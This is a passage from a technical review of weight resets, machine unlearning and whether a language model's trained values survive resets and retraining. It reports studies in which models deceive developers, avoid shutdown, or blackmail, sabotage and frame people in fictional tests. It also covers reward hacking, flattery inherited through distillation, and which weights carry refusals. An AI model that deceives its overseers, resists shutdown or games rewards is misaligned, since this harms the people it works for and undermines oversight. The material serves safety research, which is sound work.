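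Other groups have also reset weights and then retrained, but with more careful choices of which weights to reset. In *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024) compute small changes to each face the network should forget that would raise the network's error. They then compare the gradients that the face and the change produce in each convolutional filter. They give new random values to the half of the filters where the two gradients are most alike, and train the network again on the retained data.

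The competition score uses only networks' answers to the forgotten images, although the definition concerns whole networks. A network could therefore score well while its weights still held most of what it had learned from those images.

### Relearning after a reset of the last layers

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested how quickly a network relearns removed images after its last layers are reset. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and then tried to remove half the images of one class. One method they compared discards the output layer and the last two blocks of layers, then trains replacements from scratch on the retained images. They measured relearning time as the number of epochs until the error on the removed images comes within 5% of the original network's error.

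| Method | Wrong on removed images | Test accuracy | Epochs to relearn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining without the images | 9.5% | 93.3% | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.2 |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 1.1% | 93.0% | 4.3 |
| Raising the error on removed images while training on the rest | 14.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning with noise in each update | 10.7% | 90.7% | 20.7 |

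The reset slowed relearning compared with plain fine-tuning, but the network still relearned about four times as fast as one that had never seen the images. Its remaining knowledge was also visible in its predictions. The new last layers never trained on the removed images, yet they classified almost 99% of them correctly, compared with about 90% for the fully retrained network. The early layers must have kept the information that produced this difference.

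The network trained with the method that raised the error relearned the removed images in a single epoch, even though it had made more mistakes on them than the fully retrained network. A network's behaviour can therefore be a misleading sign of how much it has forgotten. Noisy fine-tuning came closest to the relearning time of full retraining, but it lost 2.6 points of test accuracy. Its relearning time also varied widely over only three runs, so the match may be partly luck.

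Two other methods produced networks that had not relearned the images after 30 epochs. These networks can't hold less information about the images than a network that never saw them, so the extra delay must have another cause, perhaps a learned resistance to those particular answers. If the aim is to match a retrained network, relearning too slowly is also a failure.

Hsu and colleagues propose a further check that requires no relearning. They alter a removed image very slightly, many times over, and calculate

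residual knowledge = Pr[unlearned network is right] / Pr[retrained network is right]

If the unlearned network correctly classifies 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained one correctly classifies 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned network retains information about the area around the image, even if both networks give the same answer for the image itself. When the changes were barely visible, more than 7% of the removed CIFAR-10 images showed residual knowledge. Hsu and colleagues also proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that a network can satisfy the formal definition with small but non-zero ε and δ and still disagree with a retrained one near the removed images.

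### A perfect imitation that still relearns

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that matching outputs does not erase knowledge. The researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with the aim of then removing its Korean ability. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English text, and call it the oracle because it shows what perfect removal would look like.

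They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model appeared to have completely unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle on the same text. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from their starting weights. The result was the same for a 300-million-parameter model that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

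This resembles Igl and colleagues' finding that a network and its freshly initialised copy can give the same outputs on the training images while relying on different features. In both cases the new network had to learn its own way of producing the answers, and it learned only what it needed to match the teacher's outputs.

In practice there is no oracle to imitate, because making one requires filtering all the training data and starting again. Lee and colleagues instead used ordinary unlearning methods to produce the teacher. One method trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words on the unwanted material. In the arithmetic model, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 80%. The unlearned model relearned quickly, as expected. A randomly initialised student that imitated it relearned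 far more slowly, in some experiments almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The student reads Korean text or multiplication problems during this process, but it learns to match the teacher's uninformative predictions rather than the correct continuations. This works less well with a poor teacher. When another unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on the operations it was supposed to keep and about 7% on the others, the resulting student was less resistant to relearning.

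### UNDO and the price of erasure

Training a student from random weights costs as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

Here θ_suppressed is the weights of the unlearned model and N is newly sampled random noise. α controls how much of the unlearned model's weights is removed, and β scales the noise. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the original unlearned model.

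The damage step is shrink-and-perturb under another name. In their main comparison with other methods, Lee and colleagues use α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which gives

new weight = 0.4 × old weight + 0.06 × fresh random weight

Zaidi and colleagues use the same shrink factor by default, with a slightly larger noise factor of 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 1, UNDO becomes a full reset.

The amount of shrinking mattered much more than the amount of noise (β). Noise helped when α was very low but made little difference at most settings, and shrinking alone could also work. Ash and Adams's proof that shrinking preserves a network's answers covers only plain networks, and heavier shrinking damaged these language models enough that they needed more repair.

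To compare the cost of different settings with what they achieve, Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale where 0 is unlearning alone and 1 is training on perfectly filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. If relearning brings the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, robustness is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75. Compute is measured as the number of training steps for the repair divided by the number needed to train the filtered model.

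Robustness rose with α, and so did the compute needed for repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. For arithmetic, damage had little effect until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of training on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the original model, so the main saving is in labelling. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

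Two methods designed to resist relearning, one of which adds noise to a model's internal activity, worked well against brief relearning but became much less effective as relearning continued. UNDO remained effective at every strength of relearning that Lee and colleagues tried.

### A larger model and too little repair

The result was weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They had to use much milder damage (α = 0.25 and no noise). UNDO still made relearning harder, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and overall it balanced erasure and usefulness no better than other methods did.

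Stronger damage was not an option, because the model did not recover from it.

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four choices. So the setting that worked well on the small models left this model with no measurable general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, for which they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Gemma was originally trained. At α = 0.6, their small models needed about 35% of the pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. Similar shares for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. A company with the original data and enough computers could run that experiment, but until someone does, we can only guess whether the strong results carry over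 to large models.

A weak reset may even make hidden knowledge easier to recover. One of the rival defences resisted some relearning tests on Gemma but was much more vulnerable when the test began with a very mild partial reset. Lee and colleagues do not explain why. The result is broadly consistent with the view that resets restore plasticity, since a slightly reset network may learn faster while keeping most of its knowledge.

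### Shallow forgetting in language models

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on private details such as email addresses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 28 layers, on news articles and Enron emails, then tried to remove the private details. They asked for the details first directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and finally after a small amount of fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models correctly gave the private details that each method had trained on. The last column gives scores for answers to questions about the news articles.

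| Model | Asked directly | With examples | After fine-tuning | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent (raises the error on private data) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| DPO (teaches a substitute answer) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU (scrambles internal activity) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

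The amount of fine-tuning varied between models, so small differences in that column mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. For 15 of the 19 methods, the recovery rate after fine-tuning was more than 50 percentage points higher than the rate for direct questions. Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting.

To find the cause, they compared each layer's activity before and after unlearning. Methods that train the model on its answers changed mainly the layers near the output. With the best of these methods, similarity to the original stayed above 0.98 (where 1 means identical) until layer 24. RMU changed earlier layers too, with similarity falling to 0.83 at layer 20, and its recovery rate came close to that of the model that had never seen the emails. But the model treated with RMU also lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news. In the competition, Sebastian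 likewise forgot best but lost the most ability.

Chen and colleagues found a better compromise by pulling the activity from layer 20 onward back toward what it was before the model saw the emails. After fine-tuning, the recovery rate was about 30–34%, and the score on news questions stayed at 27.7. Starting at layer 16 or 24 instead gave recovery rates of nearly 50%. Even the best version left much more information in the model than RMU did.

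Forgetting also spread beyond its target. When Chen and colleagues gave the methods only part of the private data, the rest became harder or easier to recover by nearly the same amount. With one version of gradient ascent, the recovery rates after fine-tuning were 53.1% for the data the method had used and 53.3% for the rest. Details with similar gradients faded together, whether or not the people involved had emailed each other. None of these methods resets weights, but a mask that uses gradients to select weights might also have unexpected effects beyond its target.

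### Testing whether an old strategy has gone

Given these results, a network that follows the general rule after scheduled resets, even on a conflict test, may still have its memorised shortcut in its weights. Zhou and colleagues showed that damage lowers accuracy more on mislabelled digits than on correctly labelled ones, but a drop in accuracy does not measure how quickly the wrong labels would return.

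A relearning test could fill this gap. The experimenter would briefly train the reset network on data that reward the shortcut and measure how fast the shortcut returned. The comparisons would be a network trained without resets and one that had never learned the shortcut. If the shortcut returned as fast as in the network trained without resets, the resets had only hidden it. This matters for any model that will be fine-tuned later, because the new data could easily reward the shortcut again.

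After a scheduled reset, the network normally trains on the original data again, whereas UNDO repairs the network with the outputs of a teacher that no longer shows the unwanted ability. If the shortcut still helps on the original data, the network can relearn it even after a complete erasure. Under temporary forgetting, for example, the network stores the classes of common words again once the embedding resets stop.

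Replacing the original data with a teacher's outputs would help only if the teacher already behaved differently from a network that used the shortcut. The experimenter can first suppress an ability such as Korean or multiplication and check that it no longer appears in the outputs. A shortcut that gives the same answers as the general rule on all the available data is harder to remove, because the student may learn either one from the teacher's outputs. Imitation can also lose things the developer wanted to keep, such as trained values, if the teacher's answers to the repair data do not reveal them.

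## Whether a model's trained values survive a reset

Language models learn their intended behavior, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests, mostly in the later stages of training. This value training uses far less data than pretraining and usually changes the weights much less. A scheduled reset could easily damage those changes, and later training may not repair them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language model's values before and after a scheduled reset. The available evidence is indirect and comes from swapping weights between models, training finished models further, and a method that uses resets to limit unwanted change.

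### A pretrained part and a smaller change

After value training, each weight W is the sum of its value at the end of pretraining, P, and the change that value training made, V:

W = P + V

Suppose pretraining left a weight at 1.00 and value training raised it to 1.05. The table shows what three kinds of reset do to it if the fresh random draw is 0.30.

| Operation | New weight | What remains of P | What remains of V |
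| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-initialising | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrink-and-perturb (λ = 0.4, γ = 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Returning to the pretrained copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Shrink-and-perturb reduces the pretrained part of the weight and the change from value training by the same factor, leaving 0.40 and 0.02, and adds a random component of 0.03. The random component is small next to what remains of the pretrained part but larger than what remains of the value change. Returning to the pretrained copy gives back a working language model without its value training.

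Retraining on general text restores lost parts of P, because a model without them predicts text badly and training corrects this. A model that has lost only V may predict ordinary text as well as before, so its prediction error gives no direct signal to restore the values. A developer who watched only this error could conclude that the model had fully recovered.

There is some evidence that the value change can be handled separately. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) describes adding a "safety vector" to models that fine-tuning had made less safe. This cut their rate of harmful answers from 17.86% to 4.57% with little loss of performance.

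The two parts do not work independently. *SafeEvo* (2026) found circuits that support refusals in models before any safety training, and these circuits changed gradually during it. Value training may therefore work partly by strengthening or redirecting circuits that pretraining had already produced. If so, re-initialising a layer could break a refusal even where V was close to zero, and returning to the pretrained copy might leave some refusals intact.

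### Which weights carry refusals

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They built hybrid models by combining weights from a safety-trained model and a matching model without safety training. This has the same effect as resetting part of the safety-trained model to an earlier copy.

The largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so the number of requests each hybrid refused measures how much of the trained behaviour it kept. The table separates attention weights from feed-forward weights, which process each token on its own.

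| Weights from the safety-trained model | Requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Feed-forward weights in every layer | 61 |
| Attention weights in every layer | 8 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Five layers at the start, middle or end | 8 in each case |

Refusals from the two halves of the network add up to only 68, so some refusals seem to need trained weights in both halves. Blocks of layers can also interfere with each other. A hybrid with trained feed-forward weights in six of the seven blocks refused 64 requests, while one with them in all seven refused 61.

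Resetting the second half of this model's layers to their earlier weights removed 76 of the 100 refusals. In a second pair of models, the earlier layers mattered more. On one set of 30 harmful requests, keeping only the trained first half preserved 18 refusals, while keeping only the trained second half preserved none. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the same layers are safe to reset in every model.

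Zong and colleagues did not retrain their hybrids, so the results show only the immediate damage. They measured only refusals, and honesty or other values might depend on different weights.

Other studies suggest that safety behaviour can depend on a small part of a model. Zong and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which about 3% of the parameters were critical to safety. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) notes that current methods mainly change the first few tokens of a model's answer. A reset could therefore remove much of this behaviour without an obvious loss of general ability.

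An engineer could try to protect the critical weights by leaving them out of the mask, but common ways of choosing a mask might include them. LURE, for example, keeps the weights that matter most on a sample of the current training data. If that sample contains few harmful requests, weights that matter only for refusals would get low scores, and LURE would probably redraw them.

Redundancy may offer some protection. *SafeEvo* found several circuits that could each support refusals and that shared only some components. A partial reset might leave one of them working, though nobody has tested this with a reset schedule.

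### Drifting back toward pretrained behaviour

Trained values that survive the reset may still be lost during retraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing data, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. It concerns a model trained on three datasets: a very large one that stands for pretraining, a much smaller one for value training, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, at rates related by

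rate of loss on value data ≈ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the value data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of value data, k is 1,000, so a little further training would damage the model's fit to the value data roughly a thousand times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data.

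The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical weakness. It also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another. The experiments are therefore more useful than the theorem for judging what would happen after a reset.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. The later copies had a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.167 when the third copy learned from the first copy's answers and 0.235 when the first learned from the third's. However, some of the differences were tiny, and the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier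 to predict.

The second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones behaved the same way.

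Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their trained behaviour faster at first. Versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data also lost it faster at first. The ranges of model size and pretraining data are narrow, but if the pattern continues, the values of very large models will be especially easy to undo.

These experiments used data that directly opposed the trained behaviour, while retraining after a reset would normally use ordinary text. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested data closer to ordinary text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 samples of unrelated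 instruction training, this advantage had disappeared. Neutral data can therefore wear away a trained value, at least when the value came from a small amount of training.

### Elastic Reset

Resets can also protect values, if the threat comes from later training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model's answers score highly with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model is imperfect, so long training can produce answers that score well but that people would find worse, or even unintelligible. If D is the change that this later training makes to a weight, then

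W = P + V + D

Returning to a copy saved after value training removes D and keeps P and V. It also removes anything useful the model has learned since then, so a method needs to limit the harmful part of D without starting over each time.

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, do this with a running average of the weights. The policy is the language model in training. Their method works as follows:

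1. Save the starting model, and set the running average equal to it.
2. After each training step, move the average slightly toward the policy: new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × policy.
3. After a fixed number of steps, replace the policy with the average.
4. Immediately afterwards, replace the average with the starting model.
5. Continue training, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose a weight started at 1.00, training has moved it to 1.60 in the policy, and the average is 1.30. The reset sets the policy's weight to 1.30 and the average back to 1.00. Without step 4, the average would move further from the starting model with every round.

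The value of η determines how quickly the starting model's share of the average shrinks. With η = 0.995, the starting model still makes up 61% of the average after 100 updates, but less than 1% after 1,000. An average updated many more times than that between resets would be little more than a smoothed copy of the recent policy.

This kind of training usually has no replay buffer to speed recovery. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead leave the value network untouched, so the policy can relearn using a network that already predicts rewards well.

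### Three tests of reward against drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared Elastic Reset with the standard safeguard, a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the policy's answers diverge from those of a fixed reference model. Elastic Reset also used a KL penalty, but a much weaker one in the first two tests.

The first test used two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the intermediate English could degrade into a code that only the two models used. The second test trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews as positively as possible. The third trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model based on users' votes.

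| Test and measure | KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation: German quality | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Translation: English quality | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Film reviews: positivity | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Film reviews: error on real reviews (lower is better) | 33.45 | 33.32 |
| Technical answers: gain in reward | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Technical answers: coding problems solved at first try | 7.8% | 11.0% |

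The clearest result is from translation, where Elastic Reset lost very little German quality and its English was as good as that of a model whose English stage had never changed. The final measurement came only 4,000 steps after the second reset, which probably makes the method look better than it is. But after the first reset, English quality stayed above its earlier low while German quality recovered within 5,000 steps.

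The final differences in the film-review test are within the margins of error. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the models at each level of reward, those trained with Elastic Reset had drifted less. In the third test, the starting model solved 11.0% of the coding problems, a rate that Elastic Reset preserved and standard training lowered.

The researchers also tried simpler versions on the film reviews. Resetting straight to the starting model worked better at high rewards because it limited drift, while resetting to an average that never returned to the starting model worked better at lower rewards. The full method beat both, but it was still sensitive to the timing of resets, which the researchers chose by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

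None of the three tests measured honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. They show that a reset can preserve abilities the starting model had, and it is reasonable to expect the same of values if the starting model had them. If the reinforcement learning is itself the value training, resetting would remove some of the values that the training was meant to teach. Whether this kind of reset protects values therefore depends on when the developer saved the starting copy.

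### Resetting the reference model instead

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, resets the reference model rather than the policy. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues describe the method in a report from the chip company NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, puzzles and following instructions, with the objective

objective = reward term − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

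The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows as the policy changes, and it can eventually outweigh the reward and stop further progress. Liu and colleagues periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. They also clear the optimiser's state, the running record of past gradients that helps set the size of each update. The policy keeps all its weights, so this is not a weight reset in the usual sense.

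The method allowed training to continue through several stages. In one case, the coding score fell sharply when the researchers simply extended the first stage, but training recovered after a reset. By the end, the average mathematics score had risen 14.7 percentage points and the coding score 13.9.

ProRL's effect on values is almost the reverse of Elastic Reset's, because it moves the reference to the current policy instead of bringing the policy back toward the starting model. If the reference began as P + V, it becomes P + V + D, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original values as much as further drift. Small changes could add up over several resets without ever incurring a large penalty. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and instruction-following, not values, so it is unknown whether this happened. A developer could guard against it by also measuring the policy's distance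 from a fixed copy saved after value training.

### Resetting before value training

The simplest safeguard is to finish all resets during pretraining, before any value training that a reset could undo. Temporary forgetting already fits this plan because its embedding resets stop partway through training. However, the developer then cannot use resets to restore plasticity later, when the model may go through long reinforcement learning.

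Adding text about values to pretraining offers another kind of protection. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. To test the models, they had them choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown.

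| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices | On topics without synthetic documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that general text influences how a model expects an AI to behave. A model that loses its value training and then retrains on ordinary web text could pick up worse expectations. If the training mixture included suitable documents, retraining would push the model somewhat back towards good behaviour, and the pretrained copy would already have learned part of what value training aims to teach.

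The benefit persisted after Tice and colleagues trained all the models further, in the same way, to follow instructions and behave safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. Adding the documents only during the last 10% of pretraining produced most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

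These documents totaled billions of tokens, which may be why their effect lasted longer than that of the 3,000 documents Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. However, the evaluation consisted of multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how the models would act on long tasks. No model in the study had its weights reset, either.

Another approach trains a model on documents about values between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use documents that discuss a model's specification, a statement of how it should behave. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Resetting a model to a copy saved before this stage could therefore change what it learns from the same fine-tuning.

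### Restoring values after a reset

If a reset has to come after value training, a developer can mix value data into the retraining. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried a similar approach in the translation test, where they kept training the first model on its original French and English sentences alongside the new task. This preserved English quality, which stayed at 35.2 compared with 30.8 with the KL penalty. But the old data competed with the new training, and German quality was a point lower, at 32.2.

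Replay might even make values sturdier. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, temporarily switched off neurons important for safety while training models on preferred and rejected answers. Safe behaviour formed again in other parts of the network, and the finished models depended less on the original neurons. Switching the neurons off gradually worked better than switching them off all at once. The same training with no neurons switched off brought a much smaller improvement.

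This resembles forget-and-relearn applied to values, but the researchers supplied safety data throughout the relearning and switched the original neurons back on at the end, so nothing in those neurons was permanently lost. A scheduled random reset followed by training on general text would have neither advantage.

The quality of the replayed data also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested their employer Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations that offered an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model simply behaved well lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

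Another option is to save the value change before the reset and add it back afterwards, as *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* does for fine-tuned models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a related repair that copies a direction associated with refusals from the original model's weights. These methods need no retraining, but they rely on the rest of the network staying much the same. After a full re-initialisation, the new layer may represent information differently, so the saved change could help little or even do damage.

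### What distillation passes on

A developer could also use the model from before the reset as a teacher for distillation. The teacher's outputs carry information about its values that general text lacks, provided the training prompts bring it out. If the prompts are all about cooking and algebra, the teacher never refuses a dangerous request, and the student has little chance to learn when to refuse. UNDO relies on the same limitation to leave unwanted abilities behind.

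Covering more topics may not be enough, because values can depend on the kind of task. Most of the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was enough for chat but not for tasks in which the model acts on its own using software tools. They think the model there acted on expectations about AI characters that it had learned in pretraining. Distillation from chat prompts alone could easily leave the student without its teacher's values in such tasks, even if the two matched perfectly in conversation.

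Distillation also copies the teacher's faults. If the teacher has learned to flatter users, a student trained on its answers will learn to do the same. The developer would need to check the teacher first, or correct its answers before using them.

### Auditing the model afterwards

Each safeguard could fail without affecting the model's general ability, so a developer would have to test its values before and after the reset. Good results are hard to interpret if the retraining used cases similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like their misconduct test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training cases.

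Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the separate audit. Another approach combined stories about well-behaved AI with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material did not describe the test situations.

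The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the values. The result is therefore weaker evidence against elasticity than it seems. Retraining on general text after a reset would be a harder test because it would not reinforce the values in this way.

An audit after a reset should include situations that weren't used to restore the model's values, and it should cover tasks with tools as well as conversations. It should also repeat the tests after some ordinary fine-tuning, because a model can pass right after its values are restored and still lose them sooner than it would have without the reset.
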